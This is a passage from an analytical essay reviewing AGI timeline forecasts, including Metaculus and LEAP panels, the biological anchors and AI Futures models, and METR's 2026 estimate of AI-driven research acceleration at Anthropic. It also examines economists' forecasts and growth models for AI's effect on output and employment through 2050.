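| | Metaculus, October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 – June 2045 | 7.6 |
| | Metaculus, March 2026 | September 2032 | | 6.5 |
| | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | | 6.2 |

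The forecast date for weakly general AI moved about 20 months later in 19 months, so the event stayed two years away the whole time. If forecasters assume a constant hazard rate, their median should move one year later for each year that passes without the event, even if they haven't become more pessimistic about AI.

But AI progressed a great deal in those 19 months, which should have moved the forecast date closer. The question's resolution rules may be part of the reason it didn't. A company has little to gain from putting its best system through a list of tests written in 2020, so forecasters may partly be predicting when someone will choose to run them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* makes the more general criticism that resolution criteria keep confusing readers of prediction markets and Metaculus.

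For general AI, however, forecasters did change their minds. Between February and October 2025, the time remaining until the median date on Metaculus grew from about five years to more than seven and a half. It has since shortened by more than a year. The upper end of the forecast moved much more than the lower end. In eight months, the year by which forecasters were 75% confident general AI would arrive went from 2038 to 2045. Citations of a Metaculus date should therefore include the month it was read and preferably the range covering the middle half of the forecast.

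### How the short-term forecasts turned out

In LEAP's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the wave closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. It had found in September 2025 that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other tests.

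The result is a little less dramatic than it seems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them. When the institute wrote the question, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The expert forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems. Solving five is still far more than that, but each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so luck on two or three would change the score a lot.

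Forecasters in the eighth wave made a similar miss on a measure from METR, a research group that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, based on the time a skilled person would need. On 20 April 2026, the longest software tasks that an AI model could complete 80% of the time took people about an hour and a half. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the wave closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028, although that is fewer than one and a half doublings from the Mythos result.

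Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider set of forecasts with the results. He is a LEAP panelist who had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he had a reason to look for forecasts that were too slow, but he included his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI actually scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

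Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as advances they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

### From test scores to dates decades away

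The causes of these misses determine whether they bear on a date like 2050. Todd gives two reasons for his own. He had thought that progress might fall back to its slower pace from before 2024, and it didn't. That mistake is probably a reason to move an AGI forecast earlier. He had also overlooked that, under steady exponential progress, a test score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. That mistake distorts a forecast of next year's score but needn't affect a forecast of AGI.

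It is also unclear how far to move the date. If the panel has correctly judged how much progress AGI requires, but progress is twice as fast as it assumed, a wait of 24 years becomes 12 and the conditional median moves from 2050 to 2038. If all the panel's forecasts are instead about four years late, the median moves only to 2046. The misses are consistent with either correction. GPT-5.2 reached the expert forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro about five years early, while Mythos came within 10% of the METR forecast about seven months early.

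The main dispute is over whether the remaining obstacles to AGI resemble the tasks in the tests. LEAP's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the one that is hardest for AI. Many jobs involve long projects, unclear instructions and mistakes that nobody notices for months, and a programming test measures little of that. If the same methods can overcome these difficulties, the forecasting misses are strong evidence for an earlier date, but a forecast of 2050 remains reasonable if a few of the difficulties last for decades. The absence of large economic effects is only weak evidence for the later date, because businesses often adopt a technology slowly even when it works.

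Forecasters have also sometimes expected AI progress too soon. In December 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by September 2025, and in July 2026 the question was still open. This was hardly a failure, since an event with a 25% chance doesn't happen three times out of four. But it shows that people can underestimate AI scores on separate tests while overestimating how soon one system will do everything on a list.

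Skill at short-term forecasting may not carry over to long-range dates. A commenter on Todd's 2025 essay *The case for AGI by 2030* argues that the superforecasters of 2022 deserve little weight because they earned their reputation on near-term political events, seemed to know little about AI, and made forecasts of computing power that turned out very wrong. Research on AI forecasters points to a similar problem. AI systems now match the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but Astral Codex Ten reports that they did significantly worse on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?") when the institute tested them about a year ago. People may have the same weakness, and LEAP's median year for AGI is the answer to a conditional question.

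LEAP could eventually provide better evidence, because the same people forecast both benchmark scores and the arrival of AGI. In the fourth wave, a quarter of superforecasters predicted a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, while the median expert predicted 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute wants to identify the panelists who were most accurate on such questions and see what they believe about other topics. If they give much earlier dates for AGI than the panel's median of 2050, that median will be harder to defend.

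## Models that calculate an arrival date

A timeline model breaks the question of when AI will reach a milestone into smaller ones, such as how fast computing power is growing, and calculates a date from the answers. Panelists may do something similar in their heads, but a model has written steps, so anyone can change one assumption and see how far the date moves. The date still depends on judgment, because one or two guessed numbers largely determine the result in each of the models below.

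### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known early model in 2020. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, using the human brain and its evolution as reference points, or "biological anchors". Training might take as little computation as one brain performs between birth and adulthood, roughly 10²⁴ operations, or as much as all the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed, roughly 10⁴¹. She put most of her probability between these extremes, on estimates of what it would take to train an artificial neural network about as powerful as a brain.

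She then projected how much computation a developer could afford each year, given falling chip prices and rising budgets. She counted expected improvements in algorithms as extra computation, because better algorithms achieve the same result with less. Forecasters call the total "effective compute". Her estimated chance of transformative AI by a given year was the probability she had assigned to it requiring no more effective compute than a developer could afford that year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the median of her forecast as 2050.

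The training requirement affected the date most. If affordable effective compute grows tenfold every four years, an error of three orders of magnitude in the requirement, which is small in a range of seventeen, moves the date by twelve years. In 2022 Cotra changed her own median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to start the transformation and might need less training.

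Tom Davidson's later model kept this kind of training requirement and added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. It gave 2040 with his original settings. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he assumed, and the AI Futures Project reports that the same model with updated inputs gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The AI Futures Project considers the record of brain-based forecasts surprisingly good, but how good it looks depends on which forecasts one picks. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted AGI in the late 2020s, which looks much more plausible now than it did then. Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

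### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Its model estimates how much effective compute each milestone will take, based on the measured performance of AI systems rather than on the brain.

The first milestone is an automated coder, meaning AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company with 500 engineers, for example, has an automated coder if a month without AI would set its programming back further than a month without the engineers. The engineers may still be doing useful work at that point, so the company can reach the milestone before it wants to dismiss them.

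The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Getting there from an automated coder takes "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. A company with fast programmers but poor research taste would run experiments quickly but choose the wrong ones.

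The model simulates an AI company over time. People and AI systems write code and run experiments, and the supply of computing power limits how many experiments they can run. Research taste determines how much the company learns from each one. What it learns makes its software more efficient. The effective compute of its next systems is that efficiency multiplied by the computing power available for training. Those systems write better code and have better research taste, so the next round of research goes faster. Running the simulation many times with different settings gives a range of dates.

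This feedback may not cause an explosion, because good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. Progress keeps accelerating on taste alone only if AI's taste improves quickly enough to outweigh that difficulty. In some simulations, it takes months to go from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly everything. In others, progress stops accelerating and the company has to wait for more chips.

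### Task length and the choice of curve

Originally, the only method for estimating the effective compute needed for an automated coder combined METR's measurements of the longest software tasks AI could complete with a guess at how long those tasks would have to become. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo set the requirement at tasks that take a skilled person a year, completed with an 80% success rate. He estimated that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every four months.

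The Mythos preview's result in May 2026 was 3 hours and 6 minutes. If a year of work is 2,000 hours, reaching one-year tasks requires 9.3 more doublings. At Kokotajlo's rate of four months per doubling, that takes 37 months and ends in June 2029. He had previously required three-year tasks, but lowered the requirement to one year because one new model, Opus 4.6, impressed him. That change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

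The calculation assumes that every doubling takes equally long. The authors think later doublings will come faster, because AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same 9.3 doublings take 25 months instead of 37, and infinitely many doublings take 40 months.

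A physicist who blogs as titotal criticized this kind of curve in a long review of the group's first model in June 2025. titotal argued that the group had little evidence for the curve, that it largely determined their dates, and that the dates hardly responded to how capable AI currently was. The arithmetic above shows how that can happen. If today's AI could manage only one-second tasks instead of three-hour ones, the milestone would come four and a half years later with steady doubling, but less than one year later with the accelerating curve. Making the tasks ten thousand times shorter barely changes the accelerating forecast, so that forecast depends very little on the measurements.

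The AI Futures Project still argued that the curve must eventually shoot upward, but its new model let users choose steady or even slowing growth. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their method had "huge weaknesses". They wrote that nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does, and that disagreement about the curve can lead to vastly different dates.

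Researchers can test the choice of curve to some extent. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of AI ability and checked how well each predicted results that weren't used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem at length before answering. That counts against a single steady trend. But the trend could have steepened only once, when reasoning models appeared, and the accelerating curve requires it to keep steepening.

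In 2025, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that METR's trend is little help in predicting when AI could replace most workers. This is a good objection to reading a date for AGI directly off METR's graph, but a weaker one to the AI Futures Model, which uses the trend only to estimate when coding will be automated.

### Coding speed-up and revenue

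The authors now prefer to extrapolate how much faster AI makes programmers. A speed-up of 1 means AI gives no help, so they assume that the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals. If the current speed-up is *u*, the target is *U* and the excess doubles every *d* months, the speed-up reaches the target in *d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)) months.

Suppose AI makes coding 2 times faster today. The excess (the speed-up minus 1) is then 1. A tenfold speed-up means an excess of 9, which is about 3.2 doublings away. That would take about 16 months if the excess doubles every 5 months, or about 32 months if it doubles every 10.

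Kokotajlo's own inputs in August were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and a target speed-up of 20 for an automated coder, which give May 2028. The date depends much more on the current speed-up than on the target. Raising the target from 20 to the full model's 32 adds less than four months. If the current speed-up were 4, the wait would be 13 months, and if it were 1.04, the wait would be 44 months.

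The evidence is consistent with nearly that whole range. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. A METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Staff surveys suggest that the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means the excess over 1 doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo raised this doubling time to three and a half months because the latest model was unusually strong for its date, then chose five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. If staff always exaggerate the excess by the same factor, the doubling time is still right but the starting speed-up is too high.

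Staff surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's evidence in May and recommended a larger sample, different framing and finer response options.

Faster coding speeds up only part of research. If a researcher spends half her time programming and AI makes that half ten times faster, she works only 1.8 times faster overall, because she still has to decide what to try and wait for experiments to finish. The model accounts for this by treating research taste separately and limiting the computing power for experiments. It doesn't model a shortage of training data, which co-author Eli Lifland gave in December 2025 as a reason for making his own forecast later than the model's.

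The third method uses AI companies' revenue as a sign of how useful their systems are. The AI Futures Project had earlier calculated that if revenue of $20 billion kept growing 4.1-fold each year, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group acknowledged that fast-growing technology sectors have always leveled off eventually, and that nobody knows how much revenue would indicate AGI.

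All three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent, but they share the rest of the model, including its projection of effective compute, and the same few people chose the inputs to all three.

### A date that moved later, then earlier

The group's first model accompanied *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. On episode 50 of the podcast *AXRP*, Lifland said that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved somewhat later by publication, but the whole team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. The model gave a median of 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone much like the automated coder. Lifland distrusted the model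 enough to put his own median at 2030.

The December 2025 model moved the coding milestone three to five years later, to about 2032 on typical settings, mainly because the forecasters had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. They reported that these changes to the model had affected their views more than any new evidence about AI. Further improvements to the model could therefore shift the forecast again.

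In 2026 the medians for an automated coder moved earlier:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

New evidence caused much of the April change. METR's revised measurements showed faster growth, newly tested models matched that growth, and Kokotajlo and Lifland both shortened their estimates of the doubling time. In August, Brendan Halstead, the third author, gave a date of January 2029.

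The August medians don't show how uncertain the forecasts were. Lifland gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070. Kokotajlo's corresponding dates were January 2027 and April 2030. Although they had built the model together, their later dates were four decades apart. The forecasts also assumed that companies would move as fast as was technically feasible.

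### METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews.

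METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger thezvi quotes METR's main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including the caution that the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3. METR based its estimate mainly on an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

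That interval covers random error but not the choice of method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work.

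METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in research, but considered this number very uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but, in METR's view, couldn't explain why it had lasted. In October, staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these reports as very weak evidence because they came from an informal poll that people answered with little thought, and because one person's gain doesn't carry over to a whole company.

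Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public and could benefit from a reputation for rapid progress, although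 METR took no payment from the company.

Critics mostly accept that Anthropic's progress sped up but question the cause. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's scores had begun rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and before AI agents could do much research. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly about a year later, so it may just have gained the same benefit from the same training method at a later date.

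This explanation also weakens the argument that a one-off cause couldn't have lasted so long. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's scores kept rising at the new pace after 2024 without help from AI researchers.

Another critic, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the scores fit a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace. A jump that comes from a larger model won't necessarily happen again. The data cover only about a year since the change, too short a time to separate these accounts with confidence. In 2027, the scores should rise faster still if AI assistance is driving the acceleration and each model speeds up work on the next, but should keep rising at roughly the present pace if Anthropic gained once from a new training method.

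Cotra leans strongly toward the first account. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she judged that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. She calculated that a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds implies superintelligence within a year. Six years earlier, her model had given a median forecast of three decades until transformative AI.

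### The November 2026 update

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development, and they called for a pause. Lifland's previous median for that milestone had been around 2030, and Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

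The authors took METR's estimates to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is consistent with AI accounting for 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a larger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistance doesn't increase. At the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives only about 1.2. That would be unremarkable because, according to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

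The authors calculated dates for a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
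| Davidson's simple model, if AI can keep improving its software without more computing power | During 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date and has the weakest support. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three authors', the model gave less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. Observing such a speed-up may mean that something improbable has happened or that the model is wrong. Discarding all the other simulations assumes the first explanation. The authors acknowledge that the model may be wrong and examined several explanations for its failure, but reached no firm conclusion.

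The straight-line method is harder to dismiss. It gives a date in 2027 even if progress never accelerates again, so nostalgebraist's explanation wouldn't refute it. The date depends on how good AI's research taste already is, which nobody has measured directly. In a typical simulation among those the authors kept, AI in September 2026 had the taste of a median researcher at the company. METR's findings suggest caution about this, because AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, as McCandlish summarized them in the statement carried by ETV Bharat.

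The other methods add less support than their number suggests, because several extrapolate from the same company's data over roughly the same year. In a post responding to the update, thezvi found the move toward earlier dates reasonable but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%.

The condition about a slowdown also matters. If the chance of arrival in 2027 is 60% with no slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out that year, the overall chance is 45%. Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slower pace in September, so the chance of a slowdown isn't remote.

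### From an AI company to society

At first, a superhuman AI researcher would change how a few companies work. A system could reach this milestone by excelling at AI research, without being able to run a hospital ward or win a court case. Companies would still have to turn better research into AI that is good at other jobs and sell it at an acceptable price. Physical work would also require robots and factories to make them. Employers would then take time to start using AI that can do their work, a delay called the diffusion gap.

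The time needed to build and sell such AI explains only part of the gap between 2027 and the LEAP experts' 2050 median for AGI. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Such AI would have to be at least as capable as LEAP's definition of AGI requires, although it wouldn't have to be a commercial product at a set price. LEAP's figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Much of the gap therefore comes from disagreement about how soon AI that can do AI research would lead to AI that can do nearly all desk work.

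The AI Futures forecasters expect research automation to help with almost everything else, because a company could use it to build better systems for any task. But in December 2025, Lifland gave a 40% chance that going from an automated coder to superintelligence would take more than three years. Someone who thinks AI will need years of experience in each occupation, as people do, could expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and AGI as LEAP defines it decades later.

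Timing explains some of the remaining difference. LEAP's experts gave their dates about six months before METR's report, when the AI Futures researchers' own forecasts were also considerably later.

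## Forecasts of what AI will do to growth, work and society by 2050

Two people who agree that AGI will arrive in 2035 can still expect very different economies in 2050. One may expect American output to grow about 2% a year, close to its recent rate, while the other expects growth to reach 30%. Over the 24 years from 2026 to 2050, growth of 2% a year multiplies output by 1.6, 10% by about 10, and 30% by more than 500. If a household's income grew in step with output, $80,000 today would become about $129,000, $790,000 or $43 million.

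### AI on the Technological Richter Scale

In the spring 2026 wave that produced the 2050 date for AGI, LEAP's panelists also forecast where AI would rank on Silver's Technological Richter Scale by 2040. On that scale, credit cards, a technology of the decade, are at level 7, electricity is at 8, agriculture is at 9 and the rise of humans is at 10. The average expert gave AI a 35% chance of ranking at level 8, 24% at level 9 and 11% at level 10, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That leaves about 30% for level 7 or below. Superforecasters gave nearly the same answers.

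Levels 9 and 10 come closest to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, so experts on average give it roughly a 35% chance by 2040. This is well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that the panel's other answers imply. Some of the gap may arise because the Richter figures are averages, which a few very confident panelists can pull up, while the AGI figures are medians. But experts may also believe that AI could transform society before it can outperform top professionals in every desk job.

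The institute had asked the same question in the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. But most participants changed their forecast by one level or less, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

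A high level on the scale can be good or bad. Over the next twenty years, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expect AI's overall effect on the United States to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. Yet 68.4% of experts expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

Nobody can measure a level on this scale, which makes the forecasts hard to check. Forecasts of output and employment don't have that problem.

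### Economists' forecasts for 2050

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected detailed forecasts of the American economy from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average.

Participants gave their overall forecasts, then separate ones for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. The average economist gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%.

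| Group | Growth, overall forecast | Growth after rapid AI progress (10th–90th percentile) | Participation, overall forecast | Participation after rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) | 60.0% | 57.7% |

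The growth figures are annual averages for 2045–2049. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The participation figures are for the start of 2050, and the rate was 62.6% in January 2025.

These are medians, and none is close to 30% growth. Under the economists' rapid forecast, the economy in 2050 would be worth $54.7 trillion, compared with $43.7 trillion under their overall forecast. The rapid figure is 25% higher, a gap about as large as the American economy's growth since 2016. That would be a large gain, but the country had similar growth after the Second World War.

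Economists mostly explained their caution by pointing to how long electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Even so, their overall forecast of 2.5% is well above the paper's two other long-range forecasts, 1.3% and 1.6%.

Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would leave the United States with about 10 million fewer jobs by 2050 than slow progress would. They base this on the median economist's forecast of labor force participation, which is 59.2% after slow progress and 55.0% after rapid progress. A gap of 4.2 percentage points among 270 million Americans aged 16 and over comes to about 11 million people, which they round down.

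This calculation assumes that AI would have no effect if progress were slow. That is doubtful, because the slow scenario describes only 2030 and AI would have another twenty years to improve. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for lawmakers, expects labor force participation of 62.1% in the late 2040s. The economists' rapid forecast implies about 19 million fewer workers than the CBO's. Some of these people might be glad to stop working, since the same economists expect rapid progress to raise the median household's income.

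Economists also expect rapid progress to raise the richest tenth's share of wealth to 80% by 2050, from 71.2% in 2023. They expect average life satisfaction to stay roughly the same or fall slightly. GDP can miss other changes that people would care about a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasts for rapid AI progress in LEAP's tenth wave included life expectancy rising by ten years.

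### How far to trust the modest numbers

The range around the medians is wide. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* cites the paper's appendix, where the economists' 10th percentile for participation in 2050 is 45.5% in the rapid-progress scenario. When Karger and colleagues pooled the individual economists' distributions, about one-seventh of the probability in that scenario fell below 45%. Participation that low would mean tens of millions of people leaving the workforce.

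The sample is also small and selective. Of the 4,866 experts the team contacted, 147 finished the survey, and only two of the 69 economists in the final sample came from the team's list of well-known economists. The team weighted the economists' answers by experience and region, which made little difference to the main results. More worryingly, Karger and colleagues acknowledge that showing historical data in the survey may have pulled forecasts toward the past. Someone who sees a chart on which growth hardly ever passes 5% may hesitate to forecast 15%.

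Karger and colleagues concluded that economists disagree about AI's effect on growth mainly because they disagree about what a given level of AI would do. Of the variance in economists' forecasts of growth around 2050, about 80% reflected each forecaster's own uncertainty, 19.4% reflected disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI, and only 0.3% reflected disagreement about how likely each level was. Another economist, Cunningham, had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become.

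That conclusion is less reliable for 2050 than for 2030, because the method records economists' views on AI only up to 2030. If two economists give the three scenarios identical odds, but one expects AGI in 2035 and the other in 2070, their growth forecasts for 2050 will differ because they disagree about AI, and the method will count this as a disagreement about economics. The scenarios also combine software with robots, so two people forecasting for "rapid progress" may be imagining different machines. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this second problem but think it is minor.

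The survey still matters for deadline claims because it shows that many economists can imagine AI surpassing people at most tasks by 2030 without expecting the economy of 2050 to be beyond historical experience. They may be wrong, but a critic would have to show what is wrong with their economics, and arguing for an earlier AGI date wouldn't do that.

### Models in which AI does some of the work

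Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists most skeptical of large gains from AI, uses a model that divides the economy into tasks. He calculates the gain in productivity by multiplying the share of tasks that AI could affect, the average saving in labor costs on those tasks, and labor's share of total costs.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reuses the formula with 19.9% for the share of tasks and 57% for labor's share. These multiply to about 11%, so eliminating all labor from the affected tasks would save only that share of costs. Acemoglu's own estimate, as Karger and colleagues summarize it, is an extra 0.07 percentage points of productivity growth a year, or roughly 0.7% over a decade. This implies an average labor saving of about 6% on the affected tasks. The estimate is low because he thinks most of these tasks are worth little, hard to automate reliably, or both.

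The result depends heavily on that input. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* used experiments in which people did consulting, data analysis and management tasks with language models. Tasks took 8% less time with each year of progress in the models. Projecting this trend forward gave an average productivity effect of 175%, which the formula converted to a gain of about 20% over ten years.

The 20% looks too high because the calculation uses the rise in productivity where Acemoglu's formula uses the saving in cost. A worker whose productivity rises by 175% produces 2.75 times as much per hour, so each task takes 64% less labor. Using 64% instead of 175% gives a gain of about 7%. This happens to match Goldman Sachs's forecast that widespread adoption could raise world output by 7% over ten years, which *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts to 0.68%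 a year.

An extra 0.68% a year would be valuable, but it would leave growth within its normal range. The approach is reasonable for a decade in which AI helps with a fixed minority of tasks. It can't describe the scenario that most deadline claims are about, in which AI takes on more and more tasks until it can do nearly everything.

### Models in which AI replaces workers

In an ordinary economy, investment alone can't sustain very fast growth. A bakery that buys a second oven but has no second baker gains little. If a machine can do the baker's job too, the owner can double output by doubling the number of machines. Output can then grow as fast as owners can add machines.

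In a model by the economist Anton Korinek, machines can fully replace workers, wages collapse, and output grows by 18% a year. At that rate, output would multiply by about 53 in 24 years. A simple example with invented inputs gives the same growth rate. Suppose a dollar's worth of machines produces 60 cents of output a year, owners reinvest 40% of output, and 6% of the machines wear out annually. Reinvestment adds 24% to the stock of machines each year and wear removes 6%, so the stock and output both grow by 18%. If a dollar's worth of machines produced only 30 cents, growth would fall to 6%.

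Growth could also accelerate if AI does research, because better technology raises the output of every machine, and the extra output pays for more research. Karger and colleagues cite a review by Philip Trammell and Korinek of models in which this feedback makes the growth rate keep rising. In Epoch AI's GATE model, investors spend part of output on chips and AI development, the resulting effective compute determines how many tasks AI can do, and the additional output pays for the next round of investment.

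Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who helped build GATE, reviewed the arguments for and against "explosive growth", meaning growth far above recent trends. They put the chance of such growth by 2100 at about 50%, assuming someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labor. They also allowed for regulation, physical limits and difficulty in getting AI to do what people want, any of which could slow growth even if the technology worked.

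### Models with bottlenecks

Suppose the claims adjuster in the earlier example spends a tenth of her time inspecting roofs and the rest at her desk. If AI does all the desk work, she can inspect roofs all week and her company can settle ten times as many claims. However good the AI becomes, the company can't settle more than that until something else can inspect the roofs.

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built growth models on this idea. When tasks are complements, meaning that each is of little use without the others, the slowest task limits total output. If people still have to do a share *h* of the original work, and everyone moves into that work, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/*h*. The next table spreads this one-off rise over 24 years.

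| Share of work AI does at no cost | Most that output can multiply by | Extra growth per year over 24 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.9% |
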